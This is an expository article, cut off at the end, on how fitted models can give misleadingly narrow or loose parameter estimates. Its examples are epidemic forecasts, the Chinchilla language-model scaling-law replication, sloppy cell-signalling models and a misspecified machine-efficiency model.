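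*A Tutorial on Structural Identifiability of Epidemic Models Using StructuralIdentifiability.jl* describes a package that can now check for such problems before anyone fits a model. It takes the model's equations and lists the parameters, or combinations of them, that perfect data would determine. It does not show how noisy data would affect them. Karami and colleagues got narrow intervals from full-length simulated data in 104 cases. In 27 of those cases, the intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

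When two solutions exist, fitting can also end at the wrong one. Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen (2026), in *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model*, added an incubation stage to the SIR model. Swapping the incubation and recovery rates, and changing the starting numbers to match, leaves the number of infectious people unchanged, much as swapping two decay rates leaves their total activity unchanged. They ran a standard search from a million starting guesses, and about 80% led to the swapped solution. In their example, that solution needs three times the real population, so a limit on population size would exclude it. But if the share of infections reported is unknown, population size can't be used to exclude it.

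They also showed that the number of infectious people over time does determine the current reproduction number, even when an unknown share goes unreported. The current reproduction number is how many people one infected person infects on average, given how many are still susceptible. It indicates whether the epidemic is growing or shrinking, which a government can act on without knowing the final size.

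### Shorter forecasts and combined forecasts

Forecasting only a few weeks ahead avoids much of the problem, because the growth rate matters more than the ceiling over that period. An error of 0.01 per day in the growth rate changes the forecast by 15% after two weeks, 32% after four weeks and 82% after sixty days. Short forecasts help hospitals arrange staff and beds, but are of little use for deciding whether to build a new ward or order a vaccine.

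Epidemic forecasts can be uncertain even four weeks ahead. On 3 August 2020 the COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined 32 models and projected between 6,500 and 7,400 American deaths in each of the next four weeks. The 95% interval for the fourth week ran from 4,560 to 10,587 deaths.

Combining forecasts also brings in the disagreement between models, which a single model's interval leaves out. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* pooled experts' judgements from five surveys between 16 March and 4 May 2020. The experts' central estimates of American deaths by the end of the year ranged from 150,000 to more than 250,000, and the count reached 336,802. All five pooled 90% intervals contained that count, but they were very wide, with lower ends as low as 6,000 and upper ends from 517,000 to 1.7 million.

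Averaging reduces errors that differ from one forecast to another, but not errors that the forecasts share. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* compared people's two-week-ahead predictions with those of a combination of models. British cases peaked on 17 July 2021. Four weeks later, all the approaches began to underestimate deaths because they predicted a fall that did not happen.

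## The Chinchilla scaling law and its very narrow intervals

The 2020 forecasts of American deaths changed by tens of thousands within weeks, but refits can also fail by hardly moving. In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a scaling law for training language models and reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for one of its exponents. A correct fit to most of the same data gives 0.513, and the interval should have been about fifty times as wide.

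### How to split a computing budget

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its error L measures how badly it predicts on average. Machine-learning researchers call L the loss, but in this case it is a measurement, like the temperature of the pan, and not the loss of the curve fit. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed this law:

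L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the language model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited text. The five constants E, A, B, α and β have to be fitted.

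Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. A laboratory with a fixed budget of C operations can therefore train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. At the best split, making the model 1% larger and the text 1% shorter leaves the error unchanged, which requires

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The best model size therefore grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β), and the best amount of text grows as C^(1−a). If a is 0.5, a hundred times the computing power should go into a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text. An earlier law from 2020 had put a at 0.73, and laboratories had mostly been enlarging their models.

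Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with sizes from 70 million to 16 billion, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated a in three ways:

| Method | a | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best size along the training curves | 0.50 | 0.488–0.502 |
| Fit a parabola at each of nine budgets | 0.49 | 0.462–0.534 |
| Fit the whole law | 0.46 | 0.454–0.455 |

DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test, scoring 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions where Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb.

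The third interval should have looked suspicious because it was 14 times narrower than the first and 72 times narrower than the second, and it did not contain the estimate of 0.46.

### An optimiser that stopped early

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 training runs from a chart in the 2022 paper because they did not have the original data. They read model size and computing power from the position of each dot, and the error from its colour. They set aside five runs with unusually high errors and fitted the law to the other 240.

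*Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* found a standard error of 0.018 for a, which makes an 80% interval about 0.05 wide. DeepMind's published interval was 0.001 wide. Because an interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, one fifty times narrower needs 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000, and DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500.

Hoffmann and colleagues computed the published interval with a bootstrap-like procedure, in which they drew 80% of the runs at random, refitted the law, and repeated this 100 times. If they drew the runs without repeats, refits of a simple average would scatter by only half its standard error. This would explain a factor of two in the interval's narrowness and leave a factor of about 25 unexplained.

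The rest came from the optimiser, the program that searches for the parameters with the lowest loss. It changes the parameters step by step and stops when the slope of the loss, or its latest decrease, falls below a fixed threshold. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the loss over the runs instead of adding it up. The lowest point is in the same place either way, but averaging over 400 runs makes every slope 400 times smaller, so the optimiser stops much sooner.

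Some invented numbers show why this does most damage along a sloppy direction. Along each direction, the slope of the loss is twice the eigenvalue times the distance from the lowest point. Let the eigenvalue be 1 in the stiff direction and 0.0001 in the sloppy one, and let the optimiser stop when the slope is below 0.00001. It can then stop at these distances from the lowest point:

| Loss | Stiff direction | Sloppy direction |
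|---|---|---|
| Added up over 400 runs | 0.000005 | 0.05 |
| Averaged over 400 runs | 0.002 | 20 |

With the averaged loss, a search that begins 3 units from the lowest point along the sloppy direction already meets the stopping rule, so it stops where it started. Resampling the data shifts the lowest point, perhaps by a unit or two, but the new search still begins within 20 units of it and again doesn't move. A hundred refits therefore give almost the same answer, however wide a range of answers the data allow.

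Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the 2022 paper, confirmed after the replication appeared that the optimiser had stopped too early in both the main fit and the bootstrap. The parameters had barely moved from their starting values, so the spread across the refits reflected the stopping rule. The replication team wrote on Hacker News that they could reproduce the original estimates by making the same mistake with the optimiser's default settings.

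Hoffmann and colleagues searched from a grid of 4,500 starting points, but this did not prevent the error because the search stopped early from every one. The best result was just the one with the most favorable starting point. The grid may also have influenced the fitted values. It offered the same starting values for A and B, and the first fit ended with the two nearly equal, at A = 406 and B = 411. In the replication, B is more than four times A.

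### What the runs do and do not determine

For a model of size 1 billion trained on 50 billion tokens, the two fits divide the error like this:

| Fit | E | Size term | Data term | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.693 | 0.360 | 0.368 | 2.421 |
| Replication | 1.817 | 0.357 | 0.254 | 2.429 |

The totals differ by only 0.3% because the original fit's larger data term makes up for its lower E. Over the range of the experiments, the original fit is only slightly worse than the best fit, but the 240 runs together are enough to reject it. Its log-likelihood is 42 lower, and a gap of about 5.5 would be enough to reject a set of five parameters at the 95% level.

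Rounding worsened the fit even more. The paper gave β as 0.28, while a comment in its source file has 0.2849. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that this rounding alone raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. B and β can change a lot together with little effect on the fit, but changing β alone lowers the log-likelihood by another 276.

The best split of compute between model size and training text depends on how the size term compares with the data term, and the trade-off between E and the data term distorts that comparison. If the data term seems large and slow to shrink, the best split shifts toward more text. Besiroglu and colleagues put the best ratio at about 70 tokens per parameter under the original fit and about 20 under their own. Both ratios change somewhat with the compute budget. At Gopher's budget, the original fit gives a model with 40 billion parameters and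 59 tokens per parameter. The replication gives 72 billion parameters and 18 tokens per parameter, very close to the Chinchilla model that DeepMind trained.

The loosest number in the replication is B, at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. The exponent a, at 0.513 ± 0.018, looks far better determined. But most of the looseness of B comes from the unit. B is the size of the data term for a model trained on a single token, and the shortest run had 5 billion. To keep the data term fixed at 50 billion tokens while β rises by its standard error of 0.02, B has to rise by 64%, or about 1,330, which is nearly all of its standard error. If D is counted in billions of tokens, B becomes the data term at one billion tokens, and it hardly varies:

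| Fit | β | B (tokens) | B (billions of tokens) | a | Tokens per parameter at Gopher's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.285 | 411 | 1.12 | 0.457 | 59 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs | 0.366 | 2,085 | 1.06 | 0.513 | 18 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, all 245 runs | 0.452 | 12,530 | 1.07 | 0.567 | 6 |

The third row adds back the five runs that the replication set aside, which were large models trained on less than 0.4 tokens per parameter. B rises sixfold and its standard error reaches 61,650, but B stays at 1.07 when data is measured in billions of tokens. The paper lists the exponent a as 0.512 for this fit and the best ratio as 25.6 tokens per parameter. But the α and β in the same list give an exponent of 0.567, and with A and B they give about 6 tokens per parameter at Gopher's budget. With the recalculated exponent, five of the 245 runs move a by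 three of its standard errors, so it is less stable than it looked.

The standard error of 0.018 correctly measures the scatter from drawing new runs of the same kind, but it does not account for the choice of which runs the law should describe. An error in a also matters more the further one extrapolates. The ratio of tokens to parameters grows as C^(1−2a), so one standard error in a changes the ratio by a factor of about 1.5 between the largest experiments and a budget of 10²⁶ operations. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at that scale.

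Choosing the wrong ratio matters less than this range suggests, because the error changes little near the best split. If the replication is right, a laboratory that followed the original fit with Gopher's computing budget would have got an error of 1.978 instead of 1.974, and could have reached 1.978 with 11% less computing power. By the same calculation, Gopher's own split wasted about 47% of its computing power.

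The original constants did more harm when people used them for other purposes. Under the original fit, a model with 1 trillion parameters should be trained on 94 trillion tokens, compared with 26.5 trillion under the parabola method. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, a popular essay on whether laboratories would run out of text relied on the original constants, as did published estimates of the trade-off between training costs and running costs and several studies by Epoch AI, the research group that carried out the replication.

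### Changing the sizes of the models

The replication took its data from a chart whose size axis has no tick marks, so a reading error could have affected the result. Shape of Code's blog post *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) worked out sizes that differed from the replication's by about 10%. The dispute was over whether a line labelled 40 billion stands for exactly 40 billion. The other half of the chart puts it at 39.55 billion, which agrees with the replication.

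The blog's refit is still a useful test of how a 10% change in the sizes affects the fit. A fell from 482 to 370 and B rose from 2,085 to 2,399, while neither exponent moved by more than 0.02. A second fit to the same altered data gave A = 549, almost 50% higher than the first.

The original model sizes were also ambiguous. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated the sizes of 50 models from their designs and got numbers that differed from the published ones by 3.6% to 15.2%. Fitting with either set gave about the same five constants and a best ratio near 20. If every size is wrong by the same factor c, the fit can compensate exactly by multiplying A by c^α.

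Adding a constant to every model's size does more harm, because it changes small models by a larger percentage than big ones. Sizes can differ this way when researchers disagree about whether to count the table that turns words into numbers. The smallest model had 42 million parameters, and when Schaeffer and colleagues changed every size by up to 40 million in either direction, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. They concluded that laboratories can still rely on the Chinchilla rule. Their tests support that conclusion for errors in model size, but the five excluded runs are a separate problem.

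Independent experiments also support an exponent near one half. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the 2020 scaling law in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and traced its disagreement with Chinchilla to three details of how its models were trained and their compute counted. After they corrected these details, their results agreed closely with Chinchilla.

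### Parabolas that miss the lowest point

Many laboratories use the parabola method instead of fitting all five constants. For a fixed budget, they train models of several sizes, plot the error against the logarithm of the size, and fit a parabola. Its lowest point is at the best size for that budget. They repeat this for several budgets, plot the best size against the budget on logarithmic scales, and fit a straight line, whose slope is *a*.

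*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu et al., 2026) showed that this method gives wrong answers even with perfect data. The real curve is a sum of two exponentials in the logarithm of the size, one falling and one rising. If α and β differ, one side is steeper than the other, but a parabola is symmetric, so its lowest point lands slightly to one side of the true one. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the fitted line is off by 4.1% when sizes range from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best one, and by 0.3% when they range from half to twice the best one.

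Fitting a symmetrical curve shifts the estimated best model size by the same factor at every budget, so the exponent *a* stays correct. But researchers have to guess the best size before they run the experiment, and if their guesses drift further off as budgets grow, the line through the curves' lowest points tilts, which changes *a*. In simulations that combined both problems, the recommended amount of text at 10²⁴ operations was wrong by up to 35%. A bootstrap would not reveal this error, because every refit uses the same off-centre sizes and the same symmetrical curve.

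Czech and colleagues applied both methods to the published test runs for Llama 3, a family of models from Meta. The parabolas recommended about 60% more training text than a fit of the whole law. At the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, following the parabolas would waste 6.5% of the computing power, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. This estimate assumes the whole-law fit is correct, since nobody trained a second Llama 3 for comparison. After they removed the off-centre runs and the budgets whose curves had no clear lowest point, the two methods nearly agreed.

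### Solving for three constants exactly

Their alternative uses the fact that three of the five constants are easy. If someone picks values for α and β, then N^−α and D^−β are known numbers for every run. Call them x and y. The law becomes

L = E + A × x + B × y

With α and β fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds their best values in one step. The computer only has to search over α and β, solving for the other three at each pair it tries. Filimonov and Sornette's simplification of the crash formula works the same way. In *Variable Projection for Nonlinear Least Squares Problems*, O'Leary and Rust trace the general algorithm to Golub and Pereyra in 1973.

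Czech and colleagues compared the two searches on an artificial law with α = 0.465 and β = 0.155. When the search covered all five constants, the eigenvalues of the Hessian ranged from 0.000008 to 3 million, and the two flattest directions were almost purely A and B. When it covered only α and β, the larger eigenvalue was 11 times the smaller. An optimiser that stops slightly early in this smaller search ends up slightly wrong in both directions rather than far off in one. As with the crash formula, searching over fewer constants ensures that the optimiser reaches the best fit, but it does not make A or B any better determined.

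They then added noise to the artificial data and fitted it 9,216 times with each of five methods. The test was deliberately hard, with very unequal exponents and drifting sizes:

| Method | Largest error in a |
|---|---|
| Parabolas | 716% |
| All five constants, one random start | 296% |
| All five constants, grid of starts | 74% |
| All five constants, grid of starts, logarithmic form from 2022 | 44% |
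| Search over α and β only | 34% |

The last three methods were about equally accurate in a typical fit, so the original 2022 recipe works well if the optimiser converges. In a separate test under conditions that suit the parabolas, the parabola estimates still had about eight times the variance of the others.

On 217 of the Chinchilla runs, the new method gave β = 0.459 and a = 0.567, again without the five unusual runs. When a GitHub user put the five runs back and refitted, β rose to 0.680, which raises a to 0.642. The same user repeated the comparison with the Huber loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues had used. This loss squares small gaps but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so unusual runs have less influence. Putting the five runs back then raised β from 0.396 to 0.499 and a from 0.548 to 0.596.

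The one-step solution for E, A and B depends on squaring the gaps, and squaring gives the five runs a lot of weight. Switching between the Huber loss and squares therefore moves a by 0.02 without the five runs and by 0.05 with them. Adding the runs moves a by 0.05 with the Huber loss and by 0.075 with squares, about three and four times the replication's standard error. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that details of the fit can change the recommended number of tokens per parameter. Over half of those papers did not fully describe how they had done the fit.

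## A cell-signalling model whose predictions hold while its parameters do not

The original and replicated Chinchilla laws had quite different constants, yet they predicted almost the same error for a mid-sized language model. A model of signalling inside cells behaves the same way on a larger scale. It has 48 rate constants, which set how fast its chemical reactions run, and fitting it to data left every one of them uncertain by more than a factor of 50. Even so, the researchers correctly predicted how the cells would respond to a drug.

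### Two growth factors and one chain of proteins

*The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks* (Brown, Hill, Sethna and colleagues, 2004) models PC12 cells, a line of rat tumour cells that biologists use to study nerve growth. These cells divide when exposed to epidermal growth factor (EGF) and turn into nerve cells when exposed to nerve growth factor (NGF) for long enough.

The growth factors EGF and NGF act through the same chain of proteins. A receptor on the cell's surface activates Ras, which activates Raf, which activates Mek, which activates Erk. EGF switches Erk on only briefly, while NGF keeps it on. The model includes two side branches that might explain this difference, one through the protein PI3K that dampens Raf and one through the protein Rap1 that boosts Mek.

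The model consists of 28 equations for how quickly the activity of each protein changes. Brown and colleagues fitted it to 68 data points from seven experiments in four laboratories. The measurements came in different units, so the fit also needed 11 scale factors, which makes 59 fitted numbers for 68 points. The group found much the same sloppiness when they fitted the model to plentiful, perfect data generated from the model itself, so a shortage of data is not the main reason the parameters are loose.

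The data do fix some combinations of rates. If two proteins bind and separate quickly, for example, the share that is bound depends on the ratio of the binding rate to the separation rate, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. The stiffest combination in the PC12 model is a more complicated ratio between rates that activate Ras and Raf and rates that deactivate them. About 80% of the independent combinations could vary by more than a factor of ten.

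For 37 of the 48 rates, doubling that rate alone would make the fit clearly worse. The rates are uncertain because changes in the other rates can offset this effect.

### Building a parameter ensemble

Since no single set of rates deserves much trust, Brown and colleagues predicted with hundreds of sets that all fit the data. Such a collection is a parameter ensemble. Each set gets a weight that falls as its loss rises:

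weight = e^(−loss)

The loss here is half the sum of the squared gaps, after dividing each gap by its measurement error. A set whose loss is 1 above the best gets 37% of the best set's weight, and a set whose loss is 5 above it gets 0.7%. Trying every possible combination of 48 rates is out of the question, so the computer takes a random walk:

1. Start at the best fit.
2. Change the rates at random to get a candidate set.
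3. If the candidate has a lower loss, move to it. If it has a higher loss, move with a probability equal to its weight divided by the current set's weight, and otherwise stay.
4. Repeat thousands of times, so that the walk spends time in each region in proportion to its weight.
5. Keep only sets that are far enough apart in the walk to be nearly independent.
6. Run the model with every set that remains, and take the average prediction and its spread.

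Steps short enough for the stiff directions take far too long to explore the sloppy ones, while long steps in a stiff direction almost always fail. Gutenkunst and colleagues therefore used the Hessian to scale the steps, making them longer in the sloppy directions. They had to recalculate the Hessian along the way because the valley bends.

Brown and colleagues kept 704 parameter sets out of more than 15,000. They thought the loosest combinations probably vary even more than they do across these sets, because the walk had not fully explored them.

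They then used the ensemble to predict an experiment. They had expected PI3K to cut short the response to EGF, so blocking it should keep Erk switched on and turn the cells into nerve cells. The ensemble instead predicted a brief response with or without PI3K. When they blocked PI3K with a drug, Erk still responded only briefly to EGF, and the cells did not change into nerve cells.

This is good evidence for the shape of the predicted curve. It does not test the width of the predicted range, because Brown and colleagues compared the curves only qualitatively and did not count how often measurements fell inside the range.

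The ensemble can also show which predictions are too uncertain to use. When Brown and colleagues simulated blocking Rap1, the response to NGF became brief for parameter sets within one standard deviation of the average, but the result was ambiguous at two standard deviations. They called such predictions "close calls". The best fit alone would have given one definite curve. A published experiment agreed qualitatively with the average prediction.

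### Starting assumptions

The walk can fail if a parameter can grow without limit along a sloppy direction while the fit stays acceptable. Transtrum and colleagues explain that the region of very large values is then infinite. The walk drifts into it and never settles, and that region dominates the predictions.

Analysts prevent this with a prior, which gives each parameter value a weight before they look at the data. They multiply that weight by the weight from the fit. The prior has little effect in stiff directions, where the data constrain the parameters tightly, but in sloppy directions it may be the only limit on their values.

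The curve y = 1 + 1/θ from the first section shows what a badly chosen prior can do. The measurement is 1.2 with an error of 0.1, so the best fit is θ = 5. The table shows the middle of the ensemble for four priors on positive values of θ:

| Prior | Largest θ allowed | Middle value of θ | Middle value of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every θ equally likely | 100 | 31 | 1.03 |
| Every θ equally likely | 10,000 | 4,900 | 1.00 |
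| Every 1/θ equally likely | 100 | 4.9 | 1.20 |
| Every 1/θ equally likely | 10,000 | 4.9 | 1.20 |

Treating every θ as equally likely puts nearly all the weight on huge values, so it is not a neutral choice. Each of these values fits fairly badly, with y two errors below the measurement, but there are so many of them that they outweigh the good fits. The wider the range of θ the analyst allows, the further the ensemble moves from the measurement. A sensible check is to change the prior and see whether the prediction changes.

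A prior that is too narrow has the opposite effect and hides real uncertainty. *Analysis and design of single-cell experiments to harvest fluctuation information* describes a gene that makes RNA in bursts. The data fixed the total production rate, burst frequency times burst size, at 1.04 ± 0.16 per minute. The size alone was 5.0 ± 5.8 and the frequency 1.1 ± 2.8. Without the prior, the acceptable range would have extended to bursts averaging far less than one molecule, so those two error ranges partly reflect the prior as well as the data.

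### The standard-error shortcut

Running a large model thousands of times takes a lot of computing, so many researchers instead use the standard-error formula from the example of the two decaying substances. That formula treats the loss as a bowl and the prediction as a straight line.

Gutenkunst and colleagues compared the shortcut with the ensemble for one prediction of the PC12 model, the activity of Mek after a dose of NGF. The shortcut greatly overstated the uncertainty, especially in the first minutes. A measurement of three quarters of full activity at eight minutes, for example, would fall outside the ensemble's range, which would suggest that something in the model is wrong. A researcher who relied on the shortcut would see no problem, because the same measurement falls within its wider range.

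The shortcut goes wrong because it allows enormous steps along the sloppy directions, which change the prediction hugely. In the real model, the loss eventually rises for reasons that the curvature at the best fit does not capture, and the prediction may level off.

The shortcut can also understate uncertainty. With the curve y = 1 + 1/θ, it gave an upper limit of about 10 for θ, although the data allowed values up to about 250. Gutenkunst and colleagues considered this error potentially more damaging, because it can lead researchers to reject a model that agrees with the data.

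They also found that adding a prior can bring the shortcut close to the ensemble. Suppose the bowl gives a standard error of 100 for the natural logarithm of a rate, which would let the rate change by a factor of about 10⁴³. A prior with a standard deviation of a factor of 1,000 cuts that error to 6.9. The same prior barely changes an error of 0.1 in another combination of rates. Because the shortcut's answer then depends on the prior, the advice to try several priors applies here too.

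### Fitting rates together or measuring them separately

To find out whether the PC12 model was an unusual case, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, examined 17 published models, including that one, with from about ten to more than 200 parameters. The others covered subjects such as the cell cycle, daily rhythms and metabolism. In 16 of the 17, the largest eigenvalue was over a million times the smallest. The sloppy directions rarely lined up with a single parameter.

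The calculation assumed complete, error-free records of every molecule in each model, so the sloppiness did not come from missing measurements. But the calculation covered 17 models, most of them from one public database, which is not enough to show that every biological model is sloppy.

Measuring each rate separately can be an inefficient way to deal with loose parameters, as the two decaying substances show. Fitting their total activity left errors of 0.13 and 0.165 in the two rates, but the error in the predicted activity at 1.5 hours was only 0.0065 because the errors in the rates were linked and their effects nearly cancelled.

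Suppose someone measures each rate in its own experiment, with the same errors of 0.13 and 0.165. Because the errors are no longer linked, the error in the prediction becomes 0.060, about nine times as large as with the fit. To match the fit, the separate experiments would have to measure each rate to within about 0.016, eight to eleven times as precisely.

Gutenkunst and colleagues made the same comparison for the PC12 model, using the predicted Erk response to EGF with PI3K blocked. Only 24 of the 48 rates affect this prediction.

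| Information about the rates | Precision of the rates | Predicted Erk response |
|---|---|---|
| All rates fitted together to the original data | none known to better than a factor of 50 | tight |
| All 24 relevant rates measured separately | each within 25% | about as tight |
| 23 measured separately, one only estimated | 23 precise, one within a total range of a factor of 1,000 | too wide to be useful |

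The estimated rate in the last row was the rate at which Raf activates Mek. Leaving out any one of about 18 of the 24 rates had a similar effect. Every rate was better known in the last row than in the first, even though the prediction was much tighter in the first.

Gutenkunst and colleagues wrote that measuring even one rate in living cells to within 25% would be difficult. They advised modellers to fit parameters together and judge the result by its predictions. They warned that a prediction from the best fit alone has little value, because only the ensemble shows which predictions the data support.

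### A prediction that fails the condition

A prediction can hold despite poorly determined parameters only if it depends on the same stiff combinations as the data. The blocked-PI3K experiment met this condition. It used the same cells and growth factors as the original data, which already included measurements of Erk activity, the predicted quantity.

Other predictions from the same model fail. Most of its reactions involve an enzyme, a protein that changes other proteins, and an enzyme can only work so fast. If S is the amount of protein waiting for it, its speed is

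speed = k × S/(K + S)

Here k is the top speed and K is the amount of protein at which the enzyme reaches half of it. If S is much smaller than K, the speed is close to (k/K) × S, so the data determine the ratio k/K but not k or K. The table compares three enzymes that have the same ratio:

| Amount of protein S | k = 1, K = 100 | k = 10, K = 1,000 | k = 100, K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
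| 100 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 5.0 | 9.1 |

If the normal amount of the protein is 10, the speeds differ by less than 10%, which is about the error of a good measurement. But if a researcher alters the cell to make 100 times as much of it, the speeds differ tenfold. A model that fits normal cells well therefore cannot predict what happens in the altered cells.

An ensemble containing all three pairs would reveal this problem, because its predictions for the altered cells would range from about 0.9 to 9. An ensemble would not show the problem if the random walk had stopped too early along the sloppy direction, or if a narrow prior had excluded two of the pairs.

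### Can better experiments fix every rate?

The altered cells would also separate the three enzymes in a single experiment. Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010), in *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design*, argued on these grounds that loose parameters come from the choice of experiments and are not inherent to any biological model.

They simulated 164,500 possible experiments on the PC12 model. Each combined a dose of EGF, NGF or both with 100-fold increases or decreases in the amounts of up to three proteins. They chose the experiment that fixed the most parameter combinations to within 10%, then repeatedly added whichever experiment fixed the most of those that remained.

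The best single experiment fixed 29 of the 48 combinations, and five experiments together fixed all 48, along with every individual rate. Several of the chosen experiments flooded an enzyme with protein, which separates k from K, as the enzyme example suggests. Varying only the doses of growth factor never fixed more than 25 combinations.

Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna (2011) replied in *Comment on "Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design"* that part of the improvement came from having far more data. The original fit used 68 data points on a few of the proteins, while Apgar and colleagues assumed they could measure every protein at 100 time points with 10% errors. In his lecture slides *Optimal Experimental Design* (2017), Transtrum put this at about 200 times as many measurements. He added that the eigenvalues still spanned five orders of magnitude, but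 that the main conclusions of Apgar and colleagues stood.

A rough calculation suggests that more data of the same kind would not have been enough. Transtrum assumed 20% errors for the original data. By the square-root rule, 200 times as many measurements with half that error would shrink every standard error by a factor of about 28. Narrowing a rate's range from a factor of 50 to the 10% target requires shrinking the uncertainty in its logarithm by a factor of about 41, and most rates started with a range wider than a factor of 50.

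The simulations also support this conclusion. Twenty experiments chosen at random, with equally thorough measurements, left some parameter combinations poorly constrained. So did the 20 experiments that were best individually, because they tended to constrain the same combinations.

The model can still be sloppy when its rates are well determined. If its sensitivity eigenvalues span five orders of magnitude, the stiffest parameter combination is known about 300 times as precisely as the loosest. Knowing the loosest to within 10% is enough for most purposes.

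Hagen, Apgar and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Comment on “Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design”*, restated their claim as one about what is possible in principle. The two groups therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about whether knowing every rate is worth the effort. Transtrum points out that researchers need fewer experiments if they choose them to improve one particular prediction, though this often leaves the rates poorly constrained. Apgar and colleagues thought this approach would save little, since five experiments are enough to determine all 48 rates, and would leave other predictions uncertain.

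Five experiments may be too few in practice, because Apgar and colleagues calculated the Hessian at the true rates, which a real laboratory does not know when it chooses its experiments. *Trajectory-oriented Bayesian experiment design versus Fisher A-optimal design* compared two ways of choosing experiments, using artificial data from a model with 12 parameters, several of them sloppy. The method based on the Hessian did clearly worse than a Bayesian one, partly because it relied on an unreliable best fit. The five experiments also determine the rates only if the model's equations are right, and can ruin the fit if they are not, as the next section explains.

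### Weak evidence for the mechanism

Very different rates can produce the same behaviour, so a model's predictions can hold even when its parameters are poorly known. For the same reason, a good fit is weak evidence for the model's mechanism. *Simulating is not always understanding* illustrates this with the cell cycle in frog eggs.

A detailed model of the cycle tracks five quantities and has 13 free parameters. A simpler one tracks two quantities and has three free parameters, because it replaces a group of reactions with a response curve that researchers measured directly. Both give similar oscillations. In the detailed model, many different rates of making and breaking down the protein cyclin B can give a 40-minute cycle, because changes in the other rates can compensate. The measured curve in the simpler model allows much less of this compensation.

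The PC12 model has similar rivals. Transtrum and colleagues describe a reduced version with six equations and 12 parameters that fits the same data and makes the same predictions. It is not sloppy, and one of its parameters combines seven of the original rates. Freeborn (2023), in *Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science*, mentions an alternative with extra reaction steps and 70 parameters. He argues that sloppiness can protect a model's success against errors in the loose parameters, but not against a better theory that nobody has thought of yet.

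Researchers can still learn about the mechanism from a good fit by comparing versions of the model. When Brown and colleagues removed the PI3K branch, the lowest loss rose by about 30% but the predictions stayed similar. The branch is therefore not needed to explain why Erk responds differently to EGF and NGF, although PI3K may still influence Erk in real cells.

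## More data for a model that is wrong

Every parameter set in an ensemble uses the same equations, so if the equations are wrong, the predictions can all be wrong together. Refitting the same equations to more data does not fix this, as with the 1960 population curve.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, studied this problem with an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. Without friction, its output would be β × effort, where β is its efficiency. The true value of β is 0.65, but friction takes a growing share of the output as effort rises:

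output = 0.65 × effort ÷ (1 + 0.05 × effort)

The machine loses 5% of its output at an effort of 1 and 17% at an effort of 4. An analyst who ignores friction fits a straight line through zero and reads the efficiency from its slope.

The standard error of that slope follows the same formula as for the spring, except that efforts are measured from zero because the line has to pass through the origin. The table below assumes evenly spaced efforts from 0.1 to 4 and a typical reading error of 0.25, roughly the noise in the version that O'Hagan (2015) presented at Warwick in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*.

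| Readings | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | Intervals that contain 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.050 | 0.458–0.653 | 53% |
| 11 | 0.563 | 0.032 | 0.501–0.624 | 21% |
| 31 | 0.565 | 0.019 | 0.527–0.602 | 0.6% |
| 91 | 0.565 | 0.011 | 0.544–0.587 | almost none |

More data makes the interval narrower and less likely to contain the true value. Noise averages out because it pushes some readings up and others down, but friction pushes every reading down. The estimate therefore settles on the slope of the straight line closest to the real curve. Statisticians call this slope the pseudo-true value.

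A bootstrap would not reveal the error, because its refits would also cluster around 0.565. Checking the fit would rarely help either, because the best straight line typically differs from the real curve by only about 0.05, a fifth of the noise. With 31 readings, a standard test for curvature would detect the bend in fewer than one in five experiments, even though more than 99% of the intervals miss the true efficiency.

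### The answer depends on where the readings lie

O'Hagan fitted the straight line to readings from three ranges of effort. Standard errors are in brackets:

| Readings | Efforts 0.1 to 2 | Efforts 0.1 to 4 | Efforts 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
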